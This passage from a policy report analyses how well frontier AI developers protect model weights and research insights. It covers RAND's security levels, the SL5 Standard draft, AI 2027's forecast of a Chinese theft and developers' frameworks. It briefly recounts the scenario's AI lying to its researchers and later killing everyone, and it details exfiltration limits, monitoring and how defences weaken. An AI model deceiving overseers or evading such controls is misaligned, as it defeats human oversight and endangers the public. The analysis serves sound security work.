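- Software inside the protected setup constantly tries to send data out, to test whether the isolation works.

A company can reach SL3 and still operate like an ordinary technology company. At SL4, it has to give up speed and convenience whenever they conflict with keeping the weights secret, which many commercial developers would find harder than buying the required equipment.

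### Whether anyone can reach SL5

At SL5 the developer keeps the weights either in a completely isolated network, which may send out no more than 50 gigabytes of data a month, or inside a tamper-proof device that can run the model but can't output its weights. Organisations that issue the internet's security certificates protect their most important keys with similar devices, but RAND knew of none for AI models. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and the developer builds its own software and hardware or gets them from extremely reliable suppliers. The benchmark also calls for protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence.

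RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Its SL5 benchmark left out measures that would require novel research, but companies would still have to develop many of the products it requires. RAND did not think that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

It also expected that developers would need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues give some idea of why. A private company can check an employee's history and interview referees, but it can't run a government security clearance, and they leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. Government contractors can use encryption equipment certified by the National Security Agency and chips from a trusted manufacturing programme that are generally closed to other companies.

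The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5 and, on the default path, probably won't before AI can automate AI research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposed a national programme to give the United States the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important. That would mean starting work on hardware, buildings and staff vetting before anyone has decided to use them.

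### Why a level is more informative than a list of controls

A developer at almost any of RAND's five levels could truthfully write that it encrypts its weights, tests its security and has a dedicated security team, even though RAND's benchmarks for these measures vary widely between levels.

| Control | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 128-bit, best effort | 256-bit, with managed keys | As SL2 | Also while the model runs, where available | Nobody can recover a lost key |
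| Testing | Yearly internal review | Accredited outside testers | Elite outside team with the code and employee logins | Outside team with experience of foreign intelligence services | Adds a dedicated team that looks for unknown flaws |
| Security team | Possibly one person | On call at all hours | At least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if larger | About 100 people or more | No new figure |
| Deadline for security updates on staff devices | Two weeks | 7 days | 2 days if critical | No new figure | No new figure |
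| Independent layers of defence | None required | None required | Two | Four | Eight |

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 must have every measure from SL1 and SL2 or something equally good in its place. If a developer has the most advanced chips but keeps an old copy of the weights on an unguarded server, that copy determines its level. A developer that only lists its controls can describe the chips and leave out the server, so the list doesn't reveal what is missing.

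A developer that claims to meet a level also commits itself to a result, whereas a statement such as "We encrypt our weights" remains true even after somebody steals them. If a single disgruntled employee stole the weights, or hired testers posing as employees kept managing to, the developer would struggle to maintain that they were secure at SL3. One theft would be strong evidence against the claim but wouldn't strictly disprove it, because a system at SL3 need only be "likely" to stop such an attacker. A claim to meet SL5 is much harder to refute, because a developer could lose its weights to a top-priority state operation and still argue that its defences could plausibly have stopped most such operations.

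A developer can also meet the benchmark for a level without meeting its definition, or the reverse. It might carry out every measure on the SL3 list badly and fail to stop a criminal gang, or stop the gang with different measures. RAND intended the benchmark as a way to notice when a company consistently falls short of what experts would expect, and it wanted security teams to use their own judgement about the details.

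### How far to trust the levels

RAND says the benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are preliminary, and RAND expected to correct them. No organization certifies that a developer has reached a level, so a developer that claims SL3 has either assessed itself or relied on an assessor it chose.

A claim to meet SL2 is much easier to interpret than a claim to meet SL4, because the experts disagreed more about the upper levels and knew least about the strongest attackers. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about whether the whole approach would work at SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Several national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced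 state attacks they knew of had never become public, so published cases understate what states can do.

The scores also date from 2024. RAND classes attackers by their skilled people, time and money, and attackers need less of all three as AI models get better at hacking. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attack techniques, especially those aimed at AI systems, could change very quickly. The defences could become outdated too. Limits on outgoing data work because the weights are enormous, so these limits would stop being practical if much smaller models became dangerous.

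### The separate levels for insights

The 2024 levels don't cover insights, so in July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same five classes of attacker. They consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. To find levels that were too weak or too strong, they compared how feasible the experts thought each attack technique was with how well the experts thought the defences would counter it.

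The researchers list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new and specific to insights. The researchers also dropped some techniques, such as distillation, and added or divided others, so the remaining 38 differ from the original 38. The experts judged several techniques feasible even for amateurs, because these techniques exploit the defender's mistakes.

Researchers carry knowledge in their heads, so a developer can't confine it to a few guarded places as it can with weights. The insight levels therefore rely on compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At ISL2 developers do this informally, by sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, and staff may work remotely only from approved locations.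 ISL5 bans remote work on protected insights, bars anyone from working in more than one of the top compartments, and may require living quarters on site.

Each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level, but weight levels do not include the measures of the matching insight levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable for a company to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so a developer's claim of "SL4" for its weights does not cover its research methods. Experts from the intelligence community mostly thought physical defences such as soundproofing were essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost.

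### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard* goes furthest in turning a level into requirements that an auditor could check. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The first version (0.1) is a preliminary draft from March 2026. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it.

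The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay leaves the catalogue's text as it is, fills in blanks and adds guidance. This one uses controls from ten families:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
- programme management
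- personnel security
- system and services acquisition
- supply chain risk management
- system and communications protection
- system and information integrity

NIST did not write the overlay. NIST has a separate project on overlays for AI systems, and in January 2026 it released a discussion draft covering predictive AI.

For instance, one catalogue control requires an organisation to install double-door entry chambers at locations it chooses. The overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the protected areas. Another control restricts who may enter without an escort, and the overlay limits this to staff in the highest of five vetting tiers, with two authorised people present at all times. Links between sites need at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. An auditor could check these requirements by visiting the site and reading its records.

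Other requirements would be harder to audit. The overlay calls for a hardware limit on the data that leaves the enclosure around the weights, but each company sets its own limit based on the size of its model and the threats it expects. RAND's informal benchmark gives a figure of 50 gigabytes a month. Companies also decide how often to test their defences against exfiltration. An auditor can also confirm that a company has a defence without learning whether it works. The draft makes companies screen all incoming data for material that could sabotage their models, yet Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening can't stop sophisticated attackers.

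Unlike SL5 in the RAND report, the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so a company could satisfy every control in it and still fall well short of SL5. But the draft is broader than RAND's level in other ways, because it covers research code as well as weights, and tampering and sabotage as well as theft. A developer that says it is working towards SL5 should say which version it means.

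The draft adapts its building requirements from the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret material. It makes the developer's chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority, so a developer could declare its own buildings compliant.

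## Deciding which level is needed: the forecast of state theft in AI 2027

How much protection model weights need depends on who would try to steal them. Criminals and disgruntled employees threaten any valuable file, which is reason enough to want SL3. The case for SL4 or SL5 depends on the threat of theft by states, and *AI 2027* makes that case by forecasting such a theft, with a specific thief, motive and date.

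### Why a research model is worth more than a trade secret

An ordinary trade secret, such as a chemical process, helps a rival catch up once but doesn't speed up the rival's later research. AI 2027 forecasts that some AI models will be able to do AI research themselves, so whoever copies one gets a faster research programme as well as a product.

AI 2027 measures this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of all AI progress. A model that tripled the pace of algorithmic research would therefore only double the overall pace.

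AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with a co-author's permission, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By early 2026, OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. A year earlier, the worst a spy could do was leak research secrets, but a thief who takes Agent-1's weights could now speed up China's research by nearly 50%. In January 2027, its successor, Agent-2, triples the ordinary pace of algorithmic progress. A rival working at the ordinary pace would then fall behind by another two months' worth of algorithmic research every month. China starts about six months behind, so its deficit would double in three months, but stealing Agent-2 would let it keep competing.

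This argument works only for a thief with a lot of chips. OpenBrain fills whole data centres with copies of Agent-2, and a thief who could run only a few copies would gain much less. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, which is enough to benefit. *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode from July 2026, makes a similar point about Chinese open models when it discusses why ratios of computing power may matter more than gaps in ability. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on chip exports, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented labs near the frontier. The argument is therefore about China in particular, and it gives much less reason to worry about the dozens of other states with capable hackers.

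### The theft of Agent-2 and the security drive

In mid-2026 China's leaders have to decide when to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They expect to get perhaps one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. OpenBrain has meanwhile gone from SL2 to SL3, so it is working to keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees but not intelligence agencies.

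In AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. OpenBrain has kept the model for its own research, so China could not have bought access. An AI agent that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House.

The government then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and makes preventing another theft their first priority. OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, which slows its progress only slightly. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By May, officials are satisfied that the weights are safe for now, but they still worry about research secrets, many of which an employee could pass on in conversation. Everyone who works on the models must have a security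 clearance within two months. Some foreign employees and some people sympathetic to AI safety, whom officials see as potential whistleblowers, lose their access or their jobs, but one spy remains.

AI 2027 treats the theft as important mainly because it shortens the American lead. Later in the story, OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them, and the company has to choose between slowing down and carrying on. China is only a few months behind, which is a strong argument for carrying on. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills everyone. A reader can reject that ending and still accept that a company with a shorter lead has less time to deal with a problem it discovers.

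### Dean's version of the security levels

Dean (2025) explained the reasoning behind this part of the story in *Security Forecast*. A company is at a given weights security level, from WSL1 to WSL5, if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its frontier weights in under two months. The attacker classes are RAND's. WSL4 corresponds to a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, and WSL5 to a top-priority one.

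The two months can't include preparation, because RAND allows a year for the fourth class of attacker and several years for the fifth. They make more sense as a limit on the time spent copying the file out, and Dean converts them into a transfer rate. On that reading, a developer can raise its WSL by narrowing its outgoing connections, even if an intruder can get in as easily as before. OpenBrain restricts its connections in much the same way after the theft. RAND's SL4 also calls for vetted staff, isolated machines and a security team of about 100, so a developer could reach WSL4 while falling well short of SL4.

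The 95% figure also leaves a substantial risk of theft over repeated attempts. If an attacker tried every two months and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the developer would have about a one in four chance of losing its weights within a year, and nearly an even chance within two. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because both sides learn from each one.

Dean estimated that in December 2024 start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic were at WSL2. About 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights in their daily research, and Dean expected its defences against insiders to be too weak for WSL3. More established companies such as Google "might be at WSL3". Dean made these estimates as an outsider, without inspecting any of the companies. Even so, they identify the main obstacle to WSL3 as the number of people with access, which a developer could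 easily report in its framework.

The forecast for the following three years sets security against the value of what it protects:

| Dean's forecast | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US company, weights | WSL2 | WSL2 | WSL3 | WSL3 | WSL4 | WSL5 |
| Leading Chinese company, weights | WSL0 | WSL1 | WSL3 | WSL4 | WSL4 | WSL5 |
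| US research multiplier | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Chinese research multiplier | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |

In this forecast, the US company is still at WSL3 when its best model makes algorithmic research five times faster. China's AI research speedup is nearly as large as the American one in April 2027, soon after the theft, but by August the American speedup is two and a half times as large. The benefit of a single theft fades within months, so a thief has good reason to steal again.

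In the forecast, going from WSL3 to WSL5 takes about twelve months with the government treating it as a top priority. China reaches WSL5 slightly sooner because it has already gathered its researchers and chips in one heavily guarded zone, while American data centres are more scattered. Dean thinks private companies are likely to need substantial government support to keep foreign governments out.

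Dean grades the protection of insights separately and puts the leading US company at only level 2 in December 2026. Stealing the most important insights requires taking about a million times less data than stealing the weights.

### The workshop polls

Some of these numbers draw on anonymous polls at two security workshops. The first took place in Berkeley in November 2024, where 27 of 30 participants responded to three statements:

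| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No company will "voluntarily and successfully" reach SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

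The agreement on the first statement is striking, but that statement has a deadline of 2030, while the theft in the scenario happens in early 2027. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most security professionals do, though they may also know more about it.

The second poll had ten participants, who met online in January 2025. They gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would discover a state's theft of frontier weights within a month, and a 41.5% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's planned giant computing cluster, or one of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted both figures upwards because the scenario assumes fast progress and heavy government involvement. In the scenario, the government discovers the theft within a month, and the leading company reaches WSL5 around the end of 2027. Security therefore goes better in the scenario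 than these participants expected, which makes the forecast a poor basis for assuming that companies will be secure by 2028, even for someone who accepts the rest of it.

### What the authors asked companies to disclose

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, was calling for more disclosure before the scenario came out. In October 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball published TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which the Foundation for American Innovation republished the next day. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had just vetoed, but they agreed on four measures:

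- Companies should tell the public when a model in development first reaches a major new capability, possibly through a government institute that keeps the company anonymous.
- They should publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- They should publish their safety cases, the arguments for why their models will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary.
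- The law should protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

Kokotajlo and Ball did not propose disclosures about weight security. They wanted the public to know what AI systems could do and what their developers intended, and a description of a company's security measures doesn't help much with that. A safety case could cover theft, since a model that is harmless in its developer's hands may be dangerous in someone else's, but they didn't ask for it to do so.

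The first measure would still help someone decide which level a model needs. The scenario's argument depends on whether a company has a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and outsiders often can't tell. But foreign intelligence services would also learn from the announcement when a theft had become worthwhile. Keeping the company anonymous would help a little, though there are only a few candidates. In the scenario it would hardly matter, because Chinese spies inside OpenBrain already know what Agent-2 can do.

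Other people were asking for security information at about the same time. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the voluntary commitments sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, lists physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures among the information to share. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive expected general AI to arrive in 2026, but that the company had no plan to reach the security such AI would require by then. According to the article, if companies don't have time to prepare, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether the companies are responding adequately.

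The AI Futures Project supported SB 53 and has since asked for more than disclosure. Its domestic proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* centre on controlling when companies may develop AI above a given level of capability, but its international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, does call for security. In the plan's preferred version, the United States and China would make nearly all AI research public, including code and algorithms, but keep the weights inside data centres that could withstand theft by states. The group wants governments to enforce this security, not just require developers to describe it. Outsiders can't use this standard to assess a developer's framework until someone defines how to test it. IFP, a think tank in Washington, has proposed a step towards such a test. It wants US defence, intelligence and AI standards bodies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft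 and try them out in a government facility.

### If a similar model will soon be free to download

A state may not need to steal a model if it can download a similar one a few months later. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models with openly published weights were six to ten months behind the best closed models in hacking, and it found a narrower gap in later tests. AISI cautioned that these results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If open models do, a developer that spends heavily to keep its weights secret may delay a state's access to a similar model by only a few months.

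The value of a few months' lead depends on the speed of research. If algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as usual, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the usual pace. Open models also have to catch up with what the leading companies use internally, which can be well ahead of what they sell. Chinese companies may stop publishing their best work. Anthropic, which competes with them, reported in May 2026 that they seemed to be moving away from open release.

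Dean accepted part of the objection. In the forecast, American companies do little to improve security in 2025 because DeepSeek's open models have come so close to theirs. The objection seems right for a model that is already on sale and does little to speed up research, because a state would gain little from stealing it.

Distillation also gives China less reason to steal model weights, because it is much easier than breaking into a guarded data centre. Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier partly to large-scale distillation, along with talent and loopholes in export controls. Critics of the scenario have argued that China could get most of what it wanted through distillation.

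But distillation requires access to the stronger model's answers, and OpenBrain never offered Agent-2 to customers. A spy inside the company could collect some answers, though probably far fewer than a paying customer with thousands of accounts. Distillation is therefore a good substitute for stealing a released model but a poor one for stealing a model that only employees use. So it isn't a reason to neglect the theft of internal models, which is what AI 2027 describes.

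### Whether any level stops a determined state

Some security specialists think the top of the scale cannot be reached. In one online exchange, a supporter of strong security defined "state-proof" as an 80 to 90% chance of withstanding one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year, for two years. A critic who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could protect a file in constant use for that long. The critic also doubted that companies would adopt the measures RAND lists, having often seen organisations reject the only adequate protection as impractical, then install something weaker and treat it as equivalent.

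RAND's experts disagreed about this too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop such thefts without government help as a reason to bring AI development under the state. The two sides are partly talking about different lengths of time. A company exactly at WSL5 that faced a new attempt every two months would have only about a 54% chance of keeping its weights for two years, which would meet Dean's standard but fall far short of the "state-proof" one.

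The best reply to the critic is that delaying theft can be enough. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing humans within a year, so a defence that holds for six months covers much of the period that matters. Stronger defences also force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations, and counterintelligence is more likely to notice a larger operation. Neither point helps if AI progresses slowly, because the same secrets would then have to be protected for many years.

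Other readers of the scenario asked why China steals only one model. One of its authors called this a toss-up. AI 2027 includes only one theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second theft slower and harder, and because China, by then only two or three months behind, had less to gain. A researcher who had commented on drafts thought China would probably have stolen the weights again. Developers were getting more of their models' ability from reinforcement learning and less from size, and thieves might be able to compress what they took, so limits on outgoing data would protect less than the scenario assumed.

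The second view seems more plausible, because the benefit of the first theft fades so quickly in Dean's own figures. It also means that a developer can't treat an improvement made after one theft as permanent. A limit that would delay the theft of a ten-terabyte file by three months would delay the theft of a one-terabyte copy by only about nine days.

### The forecast in December 2026

AI 2027 forecasts that a state will steal frontier weights, and the lack of a public report is weak evidence that this hasn't already happened. Developers don't have to report a theft that injures nobody, and RAND's specialists knew of many state attacks that had stayed secret. Participants in the second workshop thought even the US government would more likely than not fail to detect a theft for at least a month.

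AI progress is easier to compare with the forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by February, progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A later update raised this estimate to about 75%. At either pace, the research models that make theft so attractive would have arrived later than forecast.

In November the same group revised its forecast. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. All six authors, including Kokotajlo and Dean, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers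 to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They warned that they had written the update in a hurry and that it might contain errors, but didn't expect these to change the main conclusions. They also wrote that if a company trains such a model soon, China could probably get its training recipe and might get the weights as well.

The forecasters' greater confidence about the recipe fits Dean's view that insights are harder to protect than weights. The dates are more worrying because, if the new forecast is right, companies will have the models before they can have the security those models need. Dean allowed a year to get from WSL3 to WSL5 with the government's full support, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

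### Which level to look for

The attacker in the scenario has spies who have been in place for years, and its government may get only one chance. That makes the theft a top-priority operation, which is RAND's fifth class of operation. SL3 fails against it, and SL4 protects only against a state's more routine operations. Even after OpenBrain reaches WSL4, US intelligence relies on spotting preparations for a larger attack, because the defences alone might not stop it.

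An unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research therefore needs SL5. No developer can reach that level yet, so a developer with such a model should at least be working towards SL4 and should admit that a determined state could probably still break in. SL3 is a more reasonable requirement for a model that is on sale and about to have open equivalents, because the more likely thieves are criminals and insiders. A reader who doubts that AI will speed up research that much can also accept less than SL5, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would still need protection from criminal gangs and terrorists.

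### Whether AI has made the attacker classes out of date

In 2024 RAND assigned budgets to its categories of attacker, from $1,000 for an amateur to $1 billion for a state's top-priority operation. A result that the UK institute, AISI, published on 1 December 2026 suggests that the lower figures are wrong. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in and, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

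GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An amateur with the $1,000 and several days that RAND allows could pay for five such runs, and a criminal gang with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000. The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools, which used to take an experienced professional.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains several ways in which the test was easier than a real theft. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI agents responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows's main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.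 The models had to recover one administrator's password data, while a weight thief would also have to find a file of several terabytes and get it out unnoticed. AISI did not grade the network on RAND's scale, but even SL2 requires a security team on call at all hours.

The models' safeguards against hacking were also off, so an amateur who buys access to GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't get what AISI tested. Someone who stole the weights would, because they could remove the safeguards. Once an openly published model becomes as capable, anyone with a big enough computer might get it too. The $168 price is best read as a forecast of what amateurs could soon do, and how far open models lag suggests that this could happen within a year.

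Other tests suggest that AI models are further from matching the attackers at the top of the scale. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. A state whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge still has abilities that nobody can buy from an AI company, though perhaps not for long. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

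Defenders have the same tools. Anthropic reported that Firefox's developers, using its model Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Such fixes help AI developers whose staff install them quickly, but they do little to protect an old copy of the weights left on a forgotten server.

Budget and headcount are therefore no longer good measures of how well an attacker can break into a network, though they still partly indicate how well it can carry out the rest of an operation. Only 15 of RAND's 38 techniques belong to ordinary computer security, and a model that can hack doesn't by itself give anyone a spy on the staff, a way past armed guards or control of a chip supplier. A lone hacker with a capable model might now break into a network as well as RAND's ten-person gang but have only an amateur's ability to use the other techniques.

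The classes are still useful if readers ignore the prices and treat each class as a description of what such a team could do in 2024. A developer that claims SL3 should then be able to stop an intruder with the skills of ten experienced professionals, even if the intruder is one person who spent $168. The claim means much less if the developer tested its defences only against people working without AI.

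## What developers' published frameworks say about weight security

Google DeepMind recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous model capability, so readers can infer which attackers the company has in mind. OpenAI lists security measures but doesn't identify the outsiders they should stop. Anthropic has described its expected attackers more fully than either, but in a voluntary policy separate from its legal framework.

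### Finding the right document

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two overlapping documents, only one of which is the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI's is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, which also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* still describes how the company manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

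Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects model weights. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023, as voluntary. Anthropic released the compliance framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to release one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published the text in an online viewer that made copying and downloading difficult. Anthropic has probably revised the document since, because its December summary of the risks covered left out harmful manipulation, which the July 2026 summary on its website includes. Saved copies may therefore be out of date.

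Google has a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and published version 3.1 of it on 17 April 2026. Google doesn't label it as its SB 53 framework, but it covers much of what the law requires, including protection of weights against theft and unauthorised modification.

A developer's legal duty to follow its framework doesn't extend to a separate voluntary policy. If OpenAI or Anthropic broke a security promise made only in its voluntary policy, California's attorney general would have a weaker case. Checking which document a commitment comes from therefore helps readers judge how enforceable it is.

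### Which attackers the companies name

Google DeepMind defines five "critical capability levels", which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. It recommends a security level for each:

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
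| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
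| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough chips could soon reach far more dangerous abilities |

Levels 3 and 4 correspond to RAND's SL3 and SL4. Google created level 2+ by adding measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" to SL2. SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers, RAND's third class, so the boundary between levels 2+ and 3 is unclear. Google says only that level 3 may add measures to prevent anyone from getting access alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving.

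Level 4 is the first security level meant to defend against intelligence agencies, and Google recommends it only for a model that can fully automate a research team. Google doesn't recommend level 5 for any model. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2, a model that speeds up research without replacing the researchers. Under Google's thresholds, Agent-2 would need only level 3, which its developer, OpenBrain, has already reached by the time of the theft.

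Google also follows RAND only in part. According to a footnote, it adopts RAND's "security goals and principles" but not its benchmarks. That is defensible, since RAND is cautious about the benchmarks itself, but a reader can't assume that a Google model at level 3 has RAND's caps on the number of people with access or its two independent layers of defence.

Anthropic's best-known list of attackers comes from the RSP as it stood in May 2025. Under what Anthropic called the ASL-3 Security Standard, it undertook to make itself "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". A forum post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, quotes the groups that Anthropic counted as in scope:

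- hacktivists
- criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- its own employees
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

The last entry covers a government that scans the whole internet for poorly secured companies. It excludes most of what worries people about states, such as a government designing a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

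The entry for employees is also narrower than it looks. Anthropic committed to controls against "basic" insider risk and put sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state out of scope. It defined a basic insider as someone without persistent or temporary access to the systems that process the weights. So the standard didn't promise to stop a researcher who works with the weights every day, although that is the insider RAND has in mind at SL3. Anthropic introduced this wording in an update on 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing that it had put the standard into effect.

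Because Anthropic named the attackers precisely, outsiders could argue about whether a particular attacker was covered, which they could not have done if it had promised only "appropriate" security. When the post accused Anthropic of falling short of its own standard, a defender replied that the attacker in question was out of scope, and the critic disputed that reading of the list. In November 2025, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, still described the attackers in and out of scope as clearly defined. Anthropic revised the RSP in February 2026 and says that the voluntary policy may differ from what the law requires. The 2025 list is therefore useful for knowing what to look for in the current documents, but it is not reliable evidence of what they promise.

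In its framework, OpenAI does not name a class of outside attacker, cite RAND or mention foreign states as possible thieves. Its entry on insider threats covers employees and contractors but doesn't distinguish those who have access to the weights from those who don't. The framework doesn't show whether OpenAI designed its defences to stop amateur hackers or intelligence agencies.

xAI and Meta have had less to say about theft by states. xAI's policy from before SB 53 was known for aiming its security at non-state attackers, which at least made clear whom it did not promise to stop. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and the disclosure duty covers only those that it keeps to itself. Both companies had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that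 these frameworks "have weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

Microsoft and Amazon also had safety policies before California's SB 53 required developers to address weight security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared their policies with those of ten other companies, including xAI and Meta, and identified weight security as one of the components the policies shared.

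### Google's reasons for not planning against states sooner

Of the three developers, only Google argues in its framework for a particular level of security, and other developers could use the same arguments.

The argument about weapons is that a model which helps people of modest means build a biological weapon would mostly help people who could not steal it. A capable gang could steal the file and sell it to them, but level 2+ is supposed to protect against gangs and insiders. The remaining risk is that a state steals the model and then passes it on or loses control of it. That seems less likely than a direct sale, though the result would be just as bad. On this point, Google's recommendation is reasonable if level 2+ does stop a well-funded gang.

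For cyberattacks, Google concedes that well-resourced states might want the model, but it still recommends level 2+. It reasons that defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt, so the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. This reasoning depends on defenders installing fixes before a thief uses the model in an attack, and many organisations are slow to update their software.

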